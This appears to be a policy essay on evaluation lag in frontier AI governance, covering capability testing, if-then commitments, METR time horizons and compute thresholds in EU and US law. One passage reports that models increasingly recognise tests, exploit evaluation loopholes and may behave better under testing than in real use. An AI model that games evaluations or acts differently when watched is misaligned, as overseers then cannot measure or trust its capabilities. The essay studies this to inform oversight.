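# Governing AI when risk evaluation always lags behind capability

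## How AI risk is evaluated and what rules can rest on instead

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, answer specialist questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and test each new one for dangerous abilities before release. Many of the safety rules for a model depend on the results, with stronger safeguards required if it turns out to be dangerous. The companies first adopted such rules voluntarily. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

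Rules that depend on test results need those results to arrive in time. Evaluation lag is the time between a model gaining a dangerous capability and someone producing a usable finding of that capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. If risk evaluation permanently lags behind capability, waiting never helps, and rules have to rest on something other than a finding of danger. But the permanence of the lag is an assumption that needs testing against the record, and much of the case for the alternatives depends on whether it holds.

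### How a developer reaches a finding

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as find software flaws or help with a biological experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports several kinds of evaluation, and its biology section shows how they fit together.

The cheapest evaluations are automated tests. On two long virology tasks, which cover the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The model met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire that test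 because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically. Like this one, every automated test is to some degree a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk a rule is aimed at.

Red-teaming puts people in the attacker's place. Specialists in chemical and biological defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a web search) to 4 (rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert). They generally worked with a version that had no refusal training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. No participant gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

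Human-uplift trials compare what people achieve with a model and without it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the ideal trial. Researchers would give determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to make and release a particular weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. This experiment is too dangerous to run, so researchers substitute harmless pathogens and shorter tasks. Anthropic ran a looser version in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said they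 could not have done the task without the model. But all five teams had the model, so that last figure is the participants' own estimate of the uplift, not a measured difference.

A risk evaluation judges how much harm a model could cause, based on its safeguards and likely users as well as capability evaluations like these. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Their capabilities are therefore identical, but their risks differ because Fable is open to the general public behind strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users.

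Anthropic assesses its biology results against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to make a new one. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold, and treated it as if it had. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, points out that most of this finding depends on the model's failures in red-teaming exercises, and therefore on human verdicts. In June, Anthropic had already called the same finding for the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment"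 than earlier ones. In November, it again found the higher threshold uncrossed, this time for Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody had stated what score would have changed the answer.

A developer can set out such a judgement more formally as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as an aspiration for AI and concedes that making them equally rigorous will be hard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already resembles a safety case. It breaks the argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) into numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and argues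 for each in turn. A regulator can dispute individual claims much more easily than an overall verdict of "low".

### How a finding triggers a safeguard

An if-then commitment is a rule that requires a stated safeguard once a model is found to have a stated capability. The fact that brings a rule into force is called its trigger. The trigger here is a test result, but in other rules it might be an amount of training compute.

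In the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, a developer takes on two duties if testing finds that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both must not deploy the model, or even keep it.

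When an evaluation finds a risk late, the safeguard arrives after users have the model or somebody has stolen the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's refusal training.

Ambiguous results are harder to deal with. The ideal experiment is out of reach, so most tests give the model an easier task than the one that matters, such as answering biology questions. Failing the easier task is some evidence that the model can't do the harder one, but passing it proves little. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own policy. It writes that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to argue that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the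 time the trial finished.

Even a poor test result is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of software flaw) in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish the minimum a model is able to do, but can't show that something is beyond its abilities.

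An if-then commitment doesn't specify what to do when tests can't settle whether its condition has been met, unless its drafters add a rule for that case. Some add a buffer, so that the safeguard applies when tests suggest that the capability is near. Otherwise somebody has to choose, as OpenAI did with its model Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. It tightened security and paused some internal activities, according to the news story *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI published its finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026),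 which reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released the model, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

For 25 days, the safeguards depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on a suspicion. The evaluation lag is a different period, which began whenever Astra gained the capability. A company can choose to act on a suspicion itself, but it has more trouble persuading others to do so. Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

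### What else a rule can rest on

A lawmaker who does not want to wait for a finding about each model can make the rule rest on:

- Inputs, meaning the computing power or money that goes into a model. For example, any developer that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model must file a safety plan.
- Physical control of chips. An AI chip slows down or stops unless its owner renews a licence.
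- Conduct, meaning the procedures that a developer follows. A developer must write down how it will control access to a new model and then do what it wrote. Skipping a step breaks the rule even if the model is harmless.
- Outcomes, meaning harm done. A developer pays compensation when its model helps someone to shut down a hospital's computers.
- Nothing beyond being in scope. Every model on offer to the public must have a filter for requests about dangerous pathogens, whatever its test scores, much as every new car must have seat belts.

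These examples are simplified, and real laws combine them. A law might use an input to decide which developers it covers and then prescribe their conduct.

All of these rules still require judgement about risk. Someone has to choose the number of operations, or decide which questions need a filter, such as those about pathogens. But that judgement concerns a whole class of models, and officials can make it before any particular model exists. Rules about outcomes do require a finding about the particular case, but that finding concerns whether a model contributed to a harm that has already happened. Bengio and colleagues note that such harms can be difficult to trace.

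Developers already move in this direction when their findings are uncertain. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with some kinds of biological research that have both peaceful and harmful uses, even though it had judged that the model did not reach the higher biology threshold.

### Precision

A rule's precision is how closely the cases it covers match the dangerous cases. A rule is less precise when it burdens safe cases (over-inclusion) or misses dangerous ones (under-inclusion).

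A speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour restricts a skilled driver on a dry, empty road who could safely do 65. It also permits 45 on ice in thick fog, which may well kill someone. Speed is a decent proxy for danger, but weather, traffic and skill matter too. Lowering the limit to 40 would rule out more of the dangerous driving in fog, but it would also restrict more good drivers. A sign that changes with the weather would reduce both errors, but it would need sensors and electronics. Or the law could require people to drive at a safe speed for the conditions, which is the closest traffic equivalent to a rule that waits for a risk evaluation. In principle that standard matches the danger perfectly, but a police officer or a court has to judge each case, often after a crash.

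Suppose that developers release 100 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A rule covers 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. It makes two kinds of error, burdening 22 safe models and missing two dangerous ones. Whether the rule is good depends on how heavy the burden is and how much damage the two missed models could do, neither of which the counts measure.

AI developers already see over-inclusion in their own filters. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many harmless requests were triggering them, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Under-inclusion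 probably attracts less notice, because a poisoner whom a filter wrongly helps won't complain the way a wrongly blocked researcher will. A legal example is a threshold based on training compute. Developers can now also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which Bengio and colleagues warn may make such thresholds less effective.

If-then commitments are meant to be highly precise. The Carnegie Endowment's example should reduce risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability", provided that developers implement it well. Good implementation matters because a test score is also a proxy. Test scores should therefore be compared with other proxies on their errors, their costs and how soon they are available.

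### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is a rule's claim to be obeyed. It rests on good reasons, proper authority and even-handed application, and a rule can have one of these without the others.

A skilled driver on an empty road can accept the speed limit even though he endangers nobody, because limits save lives overall and the police cannot examine every driver's skill. A rule triggered by training compute can offer a developer only this general kind of reason, that models of this size are more likely to be dangerous. A developer whose own model is harmless may find that reason weak. An if-then commitment gives the developer a more direct reason, that this particular model can help someone build a weapon.

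A rule's authority depends on who made it. If a resident paints "30" on the road outside his house, drivers do not have to obey it, even if he has excellent reasons. AI companies likewise cannot impose rules on one another. Anthropic's revised policy separates the measures that the company will take regardless of what others do from those that it recommends to the whole industry. Companies also lack authority from the public. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

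Even-handedness means treating similar cases alike. A sensible speed limit from a proper authority loses much of its claim to obedience if the police stop only drivers from out of town. The same problem could arise with vetted access to AI models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Two laboratories with the same credentials and purpose should get the same answer. The missing cut-off that Mowshowitz complained about also undermines even-handedness. If a developer does not state which result would cross a threshold, outsiders can't check whether it held this year's model to the same standard as last year's.

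## Whether risk evaluation will keep lagging

Evaluators lose time at several stages before they reach a finding that somebody can act on. More money and staff would shorten some stages, but others get longer as models improve. If those account for most of the delay, the lag will persist however much developers and governments spend on testing.

### Where the time goes

Somebody has to build a test before it can be used to evaluate a model, and the test stays useful only briefly. Models of different ability can all score 0% on a hard benchmark or 100% on an easy one, and the research group Epoch AI notes that models pass very quickly through the range where scores are informative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had to keep extending its tests for this reason. Most tasks in its original software suite took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones (METR, 2026).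 *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes how the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 tasks of at least eight hours to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

Running an automated test takes much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff connect the model to software tools, adjust the setup on a few practice tasks, and then launch six independent runs on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also can't test every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

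Studies with human participants are much slower. Newer models overtook one laboratory trial, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the trial's length or any figures from it, so the trial is evidence that such delays happen but not of how long they are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. That is somewhat reassuring about the models in the trial, although a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. But those models dated from mid-2025, and developers had already replaced them when the result came out in February 2026.

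Evaluators can't predict how long it will take to draw out a model's full ability, because they can't be sure when they have finished. The supporting software can make a large difference, as the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows showed, or a small one. When METR moved its tests from its own software to another framework, it compared five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software, and METR concluded that it had drawn slightly more out of them.

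Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that exploits a loophole scores higher than it should. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand to correct for this, which adds to the delay. A model that recognises a test may perform worse or behave better in it than it does for customers. Extra runs don't help with that, because they repeat the same error. The model's true capabilities or behaviour may then become clear only from what people do with it after release.

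Finally, evaluation results can be inconclusive even when they arrive promptly. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". When it wrote its policy in 2023, it hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By February 2026 it had found its pre-set capability levels much more ambiguous than expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the science of evaluation was too immature to show whether they had passed it. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with additional safeguards against weapons misuse, although they could neither prove that the models posed such a risk nor rule it out.

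Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025. In September 2026 it was still unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower biology threshold. The evaluation lag is at least sixteen months and growing if a model from the spring of 2025 already had the capability that threshold describes, but there is no lag if no model has it yet. Nobody can measure the lag until someone establishes which models, if any, have the capability. Until then, people who disagree about whether the models are dangerous will also disagree about whether the evaluators are late.

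### How far models move during a study

Suppose a study takes L months and the capability it measures doubles every D months. If the study tests the best model available when it begins, the best models will have improved by a factor of 2^(L/D) by the time it ends.

METR's measure of capability now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information, a news site cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, the measure grows about 5.7-fold (2.5 doublings) during a nine-month study, but only about 9% (0.13 of a doubling) during a two-week automated test. Most of the lag therefore comes from slow studies and the time evaluators need to build new tests, rather than from running existing ones.

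The quantity that doubles is the "time horizon", the length of task at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to finish it. For each model, it fits a curve in which the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

The 50% horizon is the task length t at which a equals b log t. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

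The horizon measures how long people take to do the tasks a model can handle, not how long the model can work unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's human testers are skilled but new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. A factor of 5.7 therefore means that models can handle software tasks that take people 5.7 times as long. It doesn't mean that the models are 5.7 times as dangerous, and a biology study goes out of date at this rate only if biological capability grows as fast. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different absolute levels.

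The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks used to measure it. METR's January figures give 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, a nine-month study would fall behind by factors of about 2.6, 4.3 and 8.5. With the older task suite, the estimate for models since 2023 was 165 days.

Equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four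 minutes, so some of the growth just after GPT-4 was probably less impressive than it looks. Today's best models have horizons far above 30 minutes, where a factor of 5.7 is a substantial step.

A more basic objection is that the benchmark exaggerates progress in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He measured time horizons, meaning the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are hard to interpret because the tasks differ so much. The growth rates are more relevant to the lag. From June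 to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. If real-world capability doubles more slowly, slow studies stay current for longer than the METR figures suggest.

How reassuring this is depends on the danger. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Success at breaking into a computer can be checked in the same way, since an exploit either works or fails. Much of the work of making a biological weapon is slow, physical and difficult to check. The 3.6-month figure is probably a fair guide for cybersecurity studies and too pessimistic for biology studies, but biology studies also take the longest.

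### Whether evaluators can catch up

Longer tests improve the measurement for a while. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's old suite gave an upper bound 4.4 times as high as the estimate, and the suite of January 2026 cut that to 2.3 times. But models soon reached the top of the new suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

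On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It estimated at least 16 hours for the model, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

METR published its next update on 20 November, with tasks that take people much longer than the original suite did. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present this update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The 196 days between the notice and the update were long enough for 1.8 doublings, so models may have improved by a factor of about 3.5 while METR was extending the range of what it could measure.

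Evaluators could instead rely on the trend and act before a slow study is complete. This is the best argument that a lag need not make findings useless, because the trend has held up well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Growth may still slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown was not yet visible in November 2026.

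Suppose lawmakers want a rule that puts a safeguard in place by the time models reach a 40-hour horizon, and the study they trust takes nine months. If the trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 5.7 in that time. They could therefore start the study and prepare the safeguard when models reach about 7 hours (40/5.7), and have the result by the time models reach 40.

That calculation needs an accurate starting point as well as an accurate trend, and the individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%,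 according to its post on its assumptions (METR 2026). ErnestScribbler also noted that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but he had no data to test this. To allow for an error of a factor of 2.3, the lawmakers in the example would have to start at about 3 hours instead of 7, and applying safeguards at that point would burden many harmless models.

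Tracking the trend also costs money. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) presents a framework for predicting detection lags and illustrates it with METR's data. In Bova's simulations, an evaluator with a limited budget who kept to the usual approach was vulnerable to substantial lags. METR's curve-fitting method reduced them, and he recommends using it more widely. The method has the advantage of using every task in the suite for its estimate, including those well below the model's limit. His results suggest that better statistics would partly address the problem, but they come from simulated evaluators and don't establish how late real ones are.

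Better access removes a different delay, because an outsider who tests only released models can't see what a developer is already running internally. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data on training runs, computing budgets and the scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed, but that the internal models make this argument much harder to maintain. The investigation still took a few months.

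METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but without that evidence, legislators have to take them largely on trust.

The access did not remove the ambiguity either. Anthropic meets its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same policy and METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed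 it. She had not worked on the report or seen the unredacted version. Either position is consistent with an interval from 1.3 to 3, which includes values on both sides of the threshold of 2.

AI might also help build the tests, but so far it has been much better at the work that tests measure than at designing them. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two verdicts are somewhat at odds, but together they suggest that models are improving at evaluation design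 and that METR can't yet rely on them to do it.

Even if that changes, the lag need not shrink. A model that can design a good evaluation can probably also speed up the research that makes the next model more capable, so L and D would fall together. At present, models do more to shorten D. Reinforcement learning has quickly improved their coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, whereas designing an evaluation or weighing an argument about risk takes judgement. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

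Interpretability monitors, which read a model's internal activity while it works, could in principle reveal that the model has recognised a test even when its answers do not show it. They could also keep running after release. But they track what a model is doing, and evaluators also need to know what it could do for a determined user. Finding out whether a novice could grow a pathogen with the model's help, for example, would still require a laboratory study.

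### A fixed, growing or shrinking lag

An evaluation lag that stays the same in months can still grow when measured in capability. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that METR's horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that the doubling time had fallen to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A six-month study would have been 0.9 doublings behind at the historical rate and 1.4 behind at the 2025 rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, it is 1.7 behind. To keep the lag constant in doublings, evaluators have to shorten their studies in proportion to the doubling time.

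The calendar delay may grow too. To find out how long a one-week task takes a person, METR has to employ somebody for a week. After five more doublings, which would take 18 months at the current pace, the tasks at the models' limit would take a person 32 weeks. Hiring more people doesn't shorten any single attempt. METR can get an answer sooner by estimating the times, as it did for most of its long tasks, but that answer is less certain.

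For some capabilities the delay can be short. OpenAI published its finding on Astra 25 days after announcing its suspicion, less than a quarter of a doubling time. The full lag was longer, but the finding still came out two days before the model. A lagging finding is still in time if it arrives before the public gets access or a thief gets the weights. Danger from a developer's own use of the model starts earlier, unless the developer has to wait for the finding before going further, as it would under proposals to make development conditional on a safety case.

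The evidence doesn't support a single permanent lag across all risks. Where a computer can check success, as with software exploits, evaluators can plausibly keep the delay to weeks if they have early access and enough hard tasks. Where a finding needs trials with people, months of delay look hard to avoid, and the results may still be ambiguous. A rule that waits for findings is therefore easier to defend for cybersecurity than for biology.

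Better records would show whether each lag is growing or shrinking. For every dangerous capability, a regulator would want to know when a model first had it, when testing began, when testing produced a usable finding and when people outside the company got access to the model. The first date is the hardest to establish, but developers could help by keeping old models and retesting them with newer tools. If the same model fails a test in March and passes it in October with better supporting software, it already had the capability in March. Dates from several generations of models would give the lag in months, and dividing by the capability's doubling time would give it in doublings. These records would still omit any capability nobody had thought to test for, so the regulator would also need reports of incidents in which users or attackers discovered one first.

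## Rules triggered by training compute or developer size

Before a model exists, its developer can estimate its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train it. Engineers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are calculations on decimal numbers. EU law attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and add heavier duties for developers with large revenues. These duties apply without a finding of danger, so evaluation lag doesn't delay them. In exchange, the laws' drafters accept triggers that are much more loosely connected to danger.

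### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve regulators' attention. Their argument starts from scaling laws, which are patterns that researchers found across many training runs. As developers use more compute to train larger models on more data, the models' prediction error falls smoothly. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.

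Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The link from error to capability is particularly uneven. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Small versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Someone who knew only the training compute could have predicted the model's error much more accurately than its arithmetic ability.

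The advantage of compute is timing. For a standard language model, developers can estimate it in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Meta had to plan both numbers before training began, so it could have calculated this estimate in advance.

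Outsiders can check a training compute figure against the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would need 200,000 chip-weeks, such as 20,000 chips for ten weeks. The real number would be higher because chips rarely reach full speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see use on this scale without learning how the model works or what data went into it. The check is weaker for a developer that owns its data centres, because no outside company keeps the records.

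Compute thresholds are also hard to game. With a given set of methods, a developer that trains with less compute gets a less capable model, which is probably less dangerous too. A developer could more easily lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without losing anything that customers value. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024 and 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold spares universities and most small firms.

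### How the EU presumption works

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities that match the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before they start a large training run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

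*Article 52* lets a developer argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees. The developer can offer evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses a risk, even if an acceptable one.

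An ambiguous test result therefore leaves the duties in place, whereas under an if-then commitment it usually leaves the safeguards off unless the drafters added a buffer. The developer also has to show only that its model scores well below rival models on the same tests, which is routine. Proving the model harmless would be harder because, as Barnett and Thiergart objected, tests can't show that a dangerous task is beyond a model.

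The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation can cover models that the threshold misses, but only after somebody has noticed what they can do, so the evaluation lag remains for those models.

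The Commission can and must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, through a delegated act (secondary legislation under powers that the AI Act gives it), but it has been slow to do so. In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to changing it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The law's text of 27 July 2026 kept the threshold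 at 10^25, and the rules became enforceable six days later (Euronews, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

### Compute and revenue in US state law

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, bases a developer's duties on training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, and developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework.

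New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now works the same way as California's law. Its first version used compute to decide which developers were large, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can afford, but a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and spend $100 million of it on a training run above 10^26 FLOP before selling anything. Its model could be as dangerous as any of OpenAI's, but the start-up would have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

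President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, combined training compute with the type of training data. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*). The type of data is almost as easy to establish in advance as the compute, and adding it let the drafters cover small specialised biology models without also covering every chatbot of the same size.

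### How quickly the proxy drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after

t = ln 10 / ln r years.

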